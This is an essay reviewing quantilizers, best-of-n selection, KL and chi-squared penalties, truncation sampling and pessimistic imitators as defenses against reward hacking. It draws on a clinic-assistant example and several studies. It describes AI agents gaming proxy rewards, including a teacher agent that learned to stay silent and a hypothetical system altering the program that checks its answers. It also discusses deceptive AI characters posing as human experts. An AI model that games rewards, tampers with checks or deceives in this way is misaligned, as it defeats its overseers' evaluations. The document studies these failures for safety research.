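In the clinic example, best-of-5 strikes patients off if that action appears in any of the five draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. It uses the neighbouring clinic 39.3% of the time, offers evening appointments 53.0% of the time, and makes reminder calls in nearly all the remaining cases. The expected U is 29.1 and the expected hidden cost is 9.8, compared with 31 and 10 for the exact quantilizer with q = 0.2. Choosing at random from the top two of ten draws raises the expected U to 30.1, and choosing at random from the top 20 of 100 raises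 it to 31.0.

Best-of-5 does slightly worse because 33% of the time (0.8⁵), all five draws fall outside the top fifth of the manager's behavior, and the assistant has to choose an action the quantilizer would have discarded.

Raising n, the number of draws, has much the same effect as lowering q. U minus hidden cost is 14 with a single draw, which is just imitation, and peaks at about 19.4 with four. With 13 draws the patients are slightly worse off than they would be with the manager, and with 100 draws U minus hidden cost falls to about −57. It is easy to draw too many candidates, because drawing more looks like taking more care.

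Small values of q also require many draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.000002 would need at least 500,000 for each decision. Designers could save some work by estimating the cut-off score once from a large sample, then drawing actions until one reaches it. But the cap would then depend on the estimate. If only 10% of the manager's actions reached a score that the designers believed 20% would reach, the cap would be 10 instead of 5.

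### Imitating the best examples

Ranking whole batches of candidates is awkward for a task made up of thousands of small movements, so the designers can instead select in advance. They record people doing the task, score each recording with U, keep the top fraction q, and train a model to imitate those recordings.

Carey tested this method in three simple simulated games, each with a proxy that differs from what the designer wants. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator that learned from all the recordings and an optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

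| Game | Human recordings | Proxy | True goal | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

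The proxies were plausible. In Hopper, for example, leaning forward correlated with better performance among human players. But in all three games, the optimizer got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers got higher true scores than the optimizer.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that "quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, because the paper treats imitation as a baseline.

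The one clear success, in Hopper, came from a value of q outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in the methods section. The Hopper agents also applied the average of the movements that the model predicted at each joint, instead of drawing a movement at random. If the selected players pushed a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, such an agent would hold it still, which none of the players did. The cap on probabilities doesn't cover an action like that, so this was a good result for selective imitation but not quite a test of a quantilizer.

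Of the three games, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden term there can only lower the true score. The theory therefore predicts the best results in that game. Yet even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the models failed to learn what made the selected games go well. Carey points out that his quantilizers could only approximate the top fraction of human behavior from a sample. At the strictest setting, q = 0.01, only about 38 recordings remain for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car, and four for Video Pinball. Some of those four games may have gone well by luck.

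Unlike the exact procedure, filtering leaves the model fewer examples to learn from as q gets smaller, so the model may play worse even as the examples get better.

### Penalizing distance from the human

Another approach is to let training change the model's behavior, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. This is close to how developers commonly train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgments of answers, then train the language model to earn a high reward from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If π(a) is the probability that the trained agent takes action a, then:

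KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/γ(a))

This is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, taken over the agent's own actions. It is zero if the agent copies the human exactly.

KL belongs to a family called the Rényi divergences, which has a parameter α:

D_α(π‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ π(a)(π(a)/γ(a))^(α−1)

Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows, the largest probability ratios count for more. In the limit only the largest one matters, so D_∞ is the logarithm of the highest probability ratio for any action.

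Maximizing expected U minus w times D_∞ produces a quantilizer. All agents whose largest ratio is M have the same penalty, w log M, so the best of them is the one with the highest expected U. By Taylor's optimality theorem, this is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. This holds for every M, so the agent with the best overall score is a quantilizer.

But w is hard to choose, because a small change in it can change q greatly. In the clinic, w = 15 gives q = 0.01, so the agent always strikes patients off, while w = 17 gives q = 0.81, which rules out only doing nothing. Designers who want a particular cap should set it directly, or penalize the largest ratio instead of its logarithm. With a weight of k on the ratio, the agent maximizes expected U − k/q, the guaranteed value from Taylor's theorem, and k = 2 gives a sensible q of 0.11.

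In practice, nobody can check the ratio for every possible action, so a training program would have to use the largest ratio in a sample. The sample would usually miss an action whose probability had risen from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best agent has a different form:

π(a) = γ(a) × e^(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The ratio now grows exponentially with the score, so there is no fixed cap. For a rare enough action with a high enough score, the ratio can be as large as you like.

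*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large ratios more than KL. Like a quantilizer, the best agent under this penalty never takes actions that score below some cut-off, but above the cut-off the ratio rises linearly with the score. If the maximum score is R, the ratio can't exceed roughly R/β, whereas with KL it can be exponential in R/β. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds either penalty directly to the quantity a language model is trained to minimize.

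For the clinic, suppose the designers set each penalty's weight so that the expected U is 31, the same as for the quantilizer:

| Method | Expected U | Chance of striking off | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 31 | 5% | 10 |
| Best-of-5 | 29.1 | 4.9% | 9.8 |
| χ² penalty | 31 | 10% | 20 |
| KL penalty | 31 | 17% | 33 |

The KL-penalized agent is closer to the manager by KL divergence, at about 0.39 compared with 0.94 for the quantilizer. It still strikes patients off more than three times as often as the quantilizer, because KL is an average and one large probability ratio needn't raise it much. If an agent copied a human 99% of the time and took a one-in-a-million action the other 1%, its KL would be only about 0.08, even though it would be 10,000 times as likely as the human to take that action.

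The KL penalty is also sensitive to inflated scores. If a bug doubled the score for striking off, to 180, the KL-penalized agent would do it 89% of the time, while the quantilizer would still do it 5% of the time.

The table favors the quantilizer because the clinic's harmful action happens to have the highest score of the manager's options. If using the neighbouring clinic were the dangerous option, the KL penalty would be much safer, since the agent with that penalty does so only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for the quantilizer. Still, the quantilizer has the better guarantee when nobody knows which action is harmful.

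### When a few errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how badly a KL penalty can fail. They treat the proxy U as the true utility V plus an error X, and ask how often X is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, and the agent raises the chance of a score above some huge level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because c/t × t = c. The KL divergence from the original model is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how rare such scores were under that model. For a heavy-tailed error, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. An agent can therefore have an enormous average proxy score and almost no KL divergence, yet have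 no more true utility than the original model.

A fixed cap on the probability ratio rules these agents out. As long as the original model's average score is finite, the chance of a score above t falls faster than 1/t as t grows, so raising that chance to c/t requires an ever larger ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 can't raise the chance by more than a factor of 5, whatever t is.

A quantilizer can't escape the problem by lowering q, however. Kwa and colleagues also analyze an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among the actions that score above some threshold. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed, independent of the true utility V, and has a much heavier tail than V, then expected true utility falls back to its original average as the threshold rises, because almost all the top-scoring actions have large errors. If the errors are independent and very light-tailed, and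 V has no upper limit, the agent's expected true utility grows without limit.

The KL result shows that certain agents exist, not that training will necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty weight would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. When they searched for high-reward strings, they found some, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would raise KL by about 13 and the average reward by only about 0.02.

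That is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and light tails aren't enough on their own. Earlier experiments found that true performance fell when training optimized too hard against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments weren't independent of quality. An answer that exploits a mistake in the reward model may well be worse in other ways too.

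One remedy is to bound the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the catastrophe but may introduce another mistake. For example, a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Replacing a score with its percentile among the model's own answers bounds the score, and so caps how much the KL-penalized agent can raise the probability of any answer. If the agent multiplies the model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(λx), where x is the percentile from 0 to 1, the largest factor is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is only slightly more than λ when λ is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces "best-of-Poisson", which approximates this agent with little computation. It is best-of-n with a random number of draws, and its cap is the average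 number of draws. KL penalties and best-of-n therefore resemble the quantilizer much more closely when scores are percentiles than when they are raw.

Later researchers have tried adjusting caution to the situation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the reward's tail is for each prompt, then selects strongly when the tail looks light and cautiously when it looks heavy. It reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it has the same weakness as Kwa and colleagues' test, since it measures the tail of the rewards while the tail of the errors remains a guess.

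*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Dropping the KL penalty did no harm with that model, but it led to a large divergence and poor performance with an ordinary reward model. This matters because, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent work on language models sometimes omits the penalty.

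### Too much selection in language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from best-of-n, which is easy to run on any language model. In this work, answers typically improve as n rises, then get worse.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, but their theorem also allows the other three patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* has small worked examples of two of the patterns. With one proxy, training raises the true reward from about 0.31 to 0.67, and further optimization lowers it to 0.40. With another proxy, the true reward falls from the start, whether the designers train the model or select among its answers, so the best quantilizer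 in that case is the one with q = 1.

Since there is at most one peak, designers can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues first built an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy was accurate except among its own top scorers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. They tested a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n draws at random, with a preference for high scores. Even when this flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, the softer version achieved about 10% more true reward than the ordinary version from around n = 50.

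They then tried a more realistic setup, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which was treated as the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. When too much selection made results worse, the researchers could find the best n or the best degree of softness and stop there. Not selecting at all was best if the proxy always disagreed with the larger model.

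To choose n, designers first have to score a sample of answers with a trusted judge, such as a more expensive model. This seems fine for ordinary quality, but not for rare disasters, which the sample would probably miss.

Huang and colleagues tested stronger selection. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question in several mathematics and science benchmarks, and scored them with four reward models of different sizes. In one comparison, they used a small language model and picked the best of 8,192 answers, which has the same cap as a quantilizer with q of about 0.00012. On school-level mathematics problems, with the smallest reward model, this made accuracy 5.6% lower than without selection. Their χ² method made it 0.9% higher, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%.

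Strong selection was harmful when the score was poor and quite successful when it was good. The χ² method did better on average, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favored it somewhat, because the researchers chose its best penalty weight but kept n fixed at 8,192. A smaller n might have closed much of the gap. The tests counted every wrong answer equally, so they provide little evidence about the rare, very harmful mistakes that quantilizers are meant to limit.

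The same paper's theoretical results are less favorable to best-of-n. Huang and colleagues prove that the damage from errors in the score can grow with the square root of n. This is slower than the n-fold growth in Taylor's limit because they assume a small average *squared* error, which restricts rare large mistakes. They also prove that best-of-n can fall short of the χ² method's guarantee even with the best choice of n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n can perform optimally under other measures of the score's error and the system's performance, and proposes a regularized version to avoid reward hacking.

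In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider the χ² method too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers, whether or not their scores are likely to be wrong. Their alternative, which they call caution, estimates the risk for each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably not typical, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's score.

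They tested it on a language model with three billion parameters, taking the best of up to 512 answers. For each rule, the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| How the system picks an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Highest score after the caution penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
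| Smallest caution penalty, ignoring the score | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, selecting the highest-scoring of 512 answers reduced accuracy almost to zero. Adding caution helped, but ignoring the score and taking the most typical-looking answer worked best on both this benchmark and MATH-500. The caution network had trained only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, not on either of these benchmarks. When the score is this unreliable, choosing typical answers can work better than choosing high-scoring ones.

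## What goes wrong when the model of human behaviour is imperfect

So far the clinic's assistant has used the manager's true probabilities, γ. A real assistant would use a learned model of her, γ̂, so the cap of 1/q would apply to the model's probabilities instead of hers. If the model gives some probability to an action she would never take, the assistant may take it, and the original limit on expected harm, k/q, no longer holds.

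### The corrected limit

A limit still exists, but it depends on how far the model is from the manager. One measure of this is the total variation distance, ε, which is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one distribution into the other:

ε = ½ Σ |γ̂(a) − γ(a)|

It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that never does anything the manager does. If C is the largest hidden cost any action can have, the new limit takes three steps:

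1. By the original proof, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most the model's divided by q.
2. The model's expected hidden cost is at most k + εC. It differs from the manager's only because an amount ε of probability has moved, and the worst possible move is from a harmless action to one that costs C.
3. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most (k + εC)/q.

Suppose the model is accurate except that it moves 0.001 of probability from changing nothing to deleting the queue. With k = 2, C = 100,000 and q = 0.2, the limit on the expected hidden cost is (2 + 100)/0.2 = 510. The assistant deletes the queue with probability 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, which adds 500 to the expected hidden cost. Striking patients off still adds 10, so the total equals the limit.

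| q | Chance of deleting the queue | Expected hidden cost, perfect model | Expected hidden cost, model with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 2 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 10 | 510 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 40 | 2,040 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 200 | 10,180 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 200 | 100,000 |

This is not visible in the scores. At q = 0.2, the error raises the expected U from 31 to 31.4, which looks like a small improvement.

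With a perfect model, the designers needed to limit only the manager's average hidden cost. With an imperfect one, they also need to limit the cost of each action, because her average doesn't account for actions that the model produces but she would never take. Any model that people could build would be imperfect, so the commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* who insisted on a limit for each action was right about real quantilizers.

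For the error to add no more to the limit than the manager's own expected cost does, ε must be at most 2/100,000, or 1 in 50,000. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far language models were from this accuracy. It compared the predictions of 45 models with real people's answers to multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. Its score uses total variation distance, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than guessing that all answers are equally likely. The best model scored 40.8, so it removed about 40% of the error in the uniform guess. If that guess were 0.3 away from the human distribution, the model would be about 0.18 away, which is thousands of times the maximum ε for the clinic.

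Base models scored at most 15.9. Further training to follow instructions helped on questions where people mostly agree but hurt on questions where they differ. A quantilizer has something to choose from only on the questions where people differ. Larger models generally scored better, and developers have since released much stronger models. But survey questions with a handful of options are far easier to model than free-form plans.

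Designers can check the model by drawing a million decisions from it, far more than they could ask of a real manager. If it deletes the queue once in 1,000 draws, about 3,000 draws would reveal this with 95% probability. Inspecting only the draws that score well could save effort. This kind of check works when somebody can recognize the harm on sight and the error is common enough. An error with a probability of one in a million would take about three million draws to find.

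### Which errors survive the ranking

Some errors in the model don't make the quantilizer more dangerous. Suppose the 0.001 probability went to losing patients' test results, which also has a hidden cost of 100,000 but does nothing for the waiting list. That action would rank last, so the assistant with q = 0.2 would never choose it. The assistant's expected hidden cost would stay at 10, while the imitator's would still rise to 102.

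Quantilizing therefore removes low-scoring errors and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Most of a language model's errors are probably low-scoring and harmless, since a garbled or pointless plan won't shorten a waiting list. The errors that reach the top fraction are coherent plans that would work, at least as measured by U. Among those, the plans that a conscientious manager never follows are disproportionately likely to have something wrong with them.

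A designer who checks the model by reading random samples will therefore be misled. She might correctly find that nine errors in ten are silly and harmless, but the assistant only ever acts on errors like the tenth.

### Why training tolerates the error

Developers usually train a predictive model with the log loss. For each action a in the record, the penalty is −log γ̂(a), so the model does well if it gave high probability to what people went on to do. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is the natural one. Averaged over the manager's true behavior, the penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one by:

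Σ γ(a) log(γ(a)/γ̂(a))

The extra loss from an imperfect model is the KL divergence from the human to the model. In the example, the model is wrong about only one of the actions the manager takes. It gives the action of changing nothing a probability of 0.189 instead of 0.19. The extra loss is 0.19 × log(0.19/0.189), or about 0.001 nats. A perfect model of the manager would have an average loss of about 1.320 nats, and the error raises this to about 1.321.

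The log loss penalizes a model far more for leaving out something the manager does than for including something she doesn't. If the model gave zero probability to striking patients off, the loss would be infinite the first time she did it. Training therefore pushes a model to give a little probability to nearly everything. The loss also doesn't depend on which of the actions she never takes receive this spare probability. If she neither deletes the queue nor waters the office plants, moving 0.001 of probability to either one raises the loss by the same amount.

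In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which protects the model from infinite loss. They call this picture idealized, but some such smoothing is unavoidable because the softmax, a language model's last step, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

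One bad token can also lead to others. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a much simpler model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. After they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, the text became gibberish as soon as a word was drawn from that distribution. The resulting sequence had never occurred in training, so the counts no longer helped predict the next word.

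Small errors per token also add up over a long plan, so ε can be far larger for whole plans than for single tokens. If each token had a 0.001 chance of coming from the smoothing, about 9.5% of 100-token plans would contain at least one such token, though most of those plans would presumably be odd rather than harmful.

### Cutting off the unlikely part

An obvious fix is to remove actions the model gives a very low probability before the quantilizer ranks the rest. If the clinic's designers dropped every action with a model probability below 0.005, they would exclude deletion, and the expected hidden cost at q = 0.2 would return to about 10.

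Language models commonly do something similar, called truncation, one token at a time. The best-known rules are top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In Hewitt and colleagues' view, the aim of all such rules is to recover the support of the true distribution, meaning the words that people might really have written.

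They show that top-p often does this badly. When a document begins with "Donald", one version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, that word alone reaches the cutoff, so top-p cuts every other surname. They propose ε-sampling, which keeps every token above a fixed probability (this ε is a threshold, unrelated to the total variation distance). But after "The", thousands of words are reasonable and each is rare, so a fixed threshold cuts too many. Their main proposal, η-sampling, lowers the threshold when the probability is spread over many words.

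Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how much of people's own writing these rules would forbid. They ran fiction, encyclopedia articles and news reports through five open models and counted how often the word a person had actually written fell outside the permitted set:

| Rule | Setting | Human-chosen tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 10 | 18.8% |
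| Top-k | k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p | p = 0.9 | 8.8% |
| η-sampling | threshold at most 0.0009 | 5.3% |
| ε-sampling | threshold 0.0003 | 4.2% |

The losses fell disproportionately on content words, which carry most of the meaning. Even a loss of 4.2% per token adds up over a long plan. If the losses were independent, fewer than 2% of 100-token human texts would survive intact. As Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, they probably aren't independent, so the true share could be quite different.

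Their figures also show that each rule removed about the same share of human choices as of the model's probability. If the unlikely part of the distribution were mostly noise, people would have made those choices much less often than the model predicted. In aggregate, then, most of what truncation removes seems to be real human variety. The model could still contain errors, because totals like these would not reveal a misplaced probability of 0.001.

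Losing human variety reduces a quantilizer's usefulness more than its safety. If truncation removes a fraction d of a perfect model's probability, each remaining action becomes at most 1/(1 − d) times as likely, so the limit rises only from k/q to k/(q(1 − d)). With d = 0.08, the clinic's limit rises from 10 to about 10.9. But the best ideas are often rare. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes another truncation rule, states that aggressive truncation by any method may remove a correct answer whose probability is too low to distinguish from noise.

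Ordinary token-by-token truncation can also leave the dangerous plan in place, because it removes unlikely words rather than unlikely plans. Suppose 5% of the manager's plans start with "delete", because she often deletes duplicate entries, and the model gives "queue" a 2% chance of following "delete the". Both probabilities are far above a threshold of 0.0003, so truncation keeps both words, and the plan keeps its original erroneous probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

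Recent work questions whether truncation improves ordinary output. Raising a model's temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that on models that stayed accurate as the temperature rose, no truncation rule improved accuracy at the usual temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The gains that others had reported were recoveries from a collapse that some models suffer at higher temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the evidence for min-p, a popular rule that keeps tokens at least some fraction as likely as the top one, doesn't support the claimed improvements in quality or diversity. These findings are only indirectly relevant to quantilizers, whose designers care about rare errors that might be catastrophic. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would hardly change an accuracy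 score.

### When the model misses good solutions

A model can also give too little probability to things people do. In the Sudoku example, a model that imitates the person may learn which cells she tends to fill first and how her grids usually look, but it can't follow the deductions she uses to solve puzzles. If it gets each of 50 empty cells right 83% of the time, it solves only about one puzzle in 11,000, even though nearly every digit it writes is plausible.

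The person might solve 95% of these puzzles, so quantilizing her true behavior with any q up to 0.95 would succeed every time. Quantilizing the model requires a q of about 0.00009 to succeed every time.

This is harmless in Sudoku, but in a riskier task the two kinds of error compound. When the model underestimates the probability of good solutions, designers have to lower q to find them, which makes the system more likely to pick a bad action whose probability the model overestimates. Suppose the system could also get full marks by altering the program that checks its answers, and the model gave this a probability of 0.0001. The system would cheat at most 0.05% of the time at q = 0.2, but it could cheat every time at q = 0.00009.

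A system that is only penalized for straying from the model might solve more puzzles than a quantilizer would. But it could do so by methods that the model hardly ever produces, so the designers could no longer be sure that it is working in a humanlike way. The person being modelled may have to adapt to the system, perhaps by solving puzzles with a few explicit rules that a model can learn to follow.

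### Why more data may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the overrated actions won't disappear as models improve, because even an ideal learner would still overrate some actions. They study agents that learn to earn reward under a limit on their KL divergence from a model of trusted people, and they describe quantilization as a closely related approach.

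Their ideal learner is a Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that might describe how the trusted person acts, and gives more initial weight to shorter programs. It then shifts weight toward the programs that fit the record, and averages their predictions. The argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take, because the record doesn't rule them out.
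2. An agent that seeks reward can exploit that probability by making those actions much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. "Do whatever maximizes this score" is a short instruction, even if following it is complicated.
4. An imitator that favors short programs is especially slow to rule out simple behavior in an unfamiliar situation.

If these hold, a KL constraint does little to restrain the agent once something new happens, no matter how well the person behaved.

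The proof constructs a troublesome variant of every program that predicts the person. For example, any program that predicts a clinic's manager can be given an extra clause that makes it do whatever shortens the waiting list most, once the list first passes 5,000 patients. If the list has never been that long, the original and the variant fit her record equally well, however much of it there is. The variant has less weight only because it is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight. If the clause took 20 bits, the variant would have about a millionth of the original's weight. A real clause would probably take more, but the same clause can be added to every program, so a corresponding share of the imitator's prediction switches to shortening the list by any means when it passes 5,000.

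If the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a new behavior, an agent under a KL constraint can make that behavior certain by using about 20 bits (14 nats) of its KL budget once. The imitator then assigns increasing probability to the behavior, so continuing it uses almost none of the remaining budget.

More data barely helps, because a longer record doesn't reduce the twin's weight relative to the original. It only means that the trigger has to be something that still hasn't happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent's own earlier actions may also create an unfamiliar situation.

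### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, measured against unmodified Mixtral.

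The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing because the student then tended to be silent too, and the program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. This was apparently better than the agents could reliably get by talking. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few replies to establish the silence. The model then gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the student to stay silent, but it used nearly all its budget trying and had moderate success.

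When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence over a conversation, not the divergence per token.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the model would do only once in about 22,000 tries (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Their judgment is reasonable, but they didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way. If they are right, the agent behaved very differently from people even though it stayed close to the model.

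When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also say that it didn't test the premise that high-reward policies are simple. Silence is simple, but not because it is the best behavior. The experiment did show that a reward-seeking agent can find a simple behavior to which the model assigns too high a probability, and keep doing it.

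### What carries over to quantilizers

The claims about the imitator apply unchanged to quantilizers. In a new context, a quantilizer's learned model will also give some probability to simple, inhuman behavior, and that behavior may well score highly.

A quantilizer has much less power to exploit an imperfect model, however. With q = 0.2, it can raise a one-in-a-million probability only to five in a million, whereas an agent with a 14-nat KL budget can raise it to nearly 100%. The KL divergence between a quantilizer and its model is at most log(1/q), which is 1.6 nats at q = 0.2 and 4.6 at q = 0.01. A quantilizer would need a q of about 0.000045 to have as much freedom as the 10-nat teacher.

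As with a rare disaster that the manager herself might cause, this protection helps little if the possible harm is large enough. The claim that high-reward policies are simple also matters less here, because a quantilizer may pick any overrated behavior that reaches the top fraction, however complicated.

The KL result shows that an agent can be close to the model, and the model close to the person, while the agent is still far from the person. Suppose an imitator exactly copies the faulty model of the clinic's manager. The imitator's divergence from the model is zero, and the manager's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. But the imitator's divergence from the manager is infinite, because it sometimes deletes the queue and she never does.

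Constraining the agent by total variation distance would be worse, even though that distance is a useful measure of the model's error. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent constrained this way raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. With a budget of 0.01, it would delete the queue 1% of the time even if its model of the manager were perfect.

### A model that never overestimates

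As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose that the imitator give each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it, rather than the average. Suppose three equally plausible models of the manager give deletion probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.003. The average is 0.001, which is the error in the clinic example, but the minimum is 0.

These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. This system is called a "pessimistic" imitator, and its principle is summed up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

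This imitator would suit quantilizers well because it never gives an action more probability than the person does, provided the true description of the person is among the plausible ones. The quantilizer's cap then gives Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q, which restores the original limit of k/q without ε or C. The imitator can still be badly wrong, but only by giving actions too little probability, so its errors reduce usefulness and lead to more requests for help.

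An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the chance of the imitator asking for help approaches zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task. Training several models and taking the minimum might be a step toward it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same text could easily make the same mistake.

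The approach also excludes any rare good idea that even one plausible model rules out. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, they can probably extrapolate from past normal behavior too. The first reader thinks rewards extend further, because a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if she wouldn't have taken any of the steps toward it. That seems right, but a record of human behavior gives the least assurance in such cases.

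Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. Their agent considers hugely negative rewards possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to novel schemes.

### Characters who are not human

A language model may overestimate the probability of some outputs that come from a simulated character, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. A quantilizer with a small q might select such outputs. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn calls this very bad and isn't sure how to avoid it.

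Selection can sharply favor a character such as a deceptive AI, because a high score is evidence about who wrote the plan. Suppose a deceptive AI character writes one continuation in 10,000, and that all of its plans score in the top fifth and half score in the top thousandth. It then writes 0.01% of an imitator's plans, 0.05% of those from a quantilizer with q = 0.2, and 5% of those from one with q = 0.001.

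Repairs that might catch an obviously bizarre plan are less useful against a character that poses as a human biologist. The character uses the words a biologist would use, so truncation has little to remove, and its plans may look excellent to a person who inspects them. Better learning won't necessarily help either, because if the training text includes stories about deceptive machines, or text that AI systems wrote, an accurate model of that text should reproduce some of it.

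One commenter suggests that designers could ask only for the work of a pretty good biologist and feed the results back into the model's training, so that its standard for "pretty good" slowly rises. Jermyn thinks this might avoid a sudden switch from humanlike to AI-like characters, but he doesn't find it very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from a median human to a dangerous AI.

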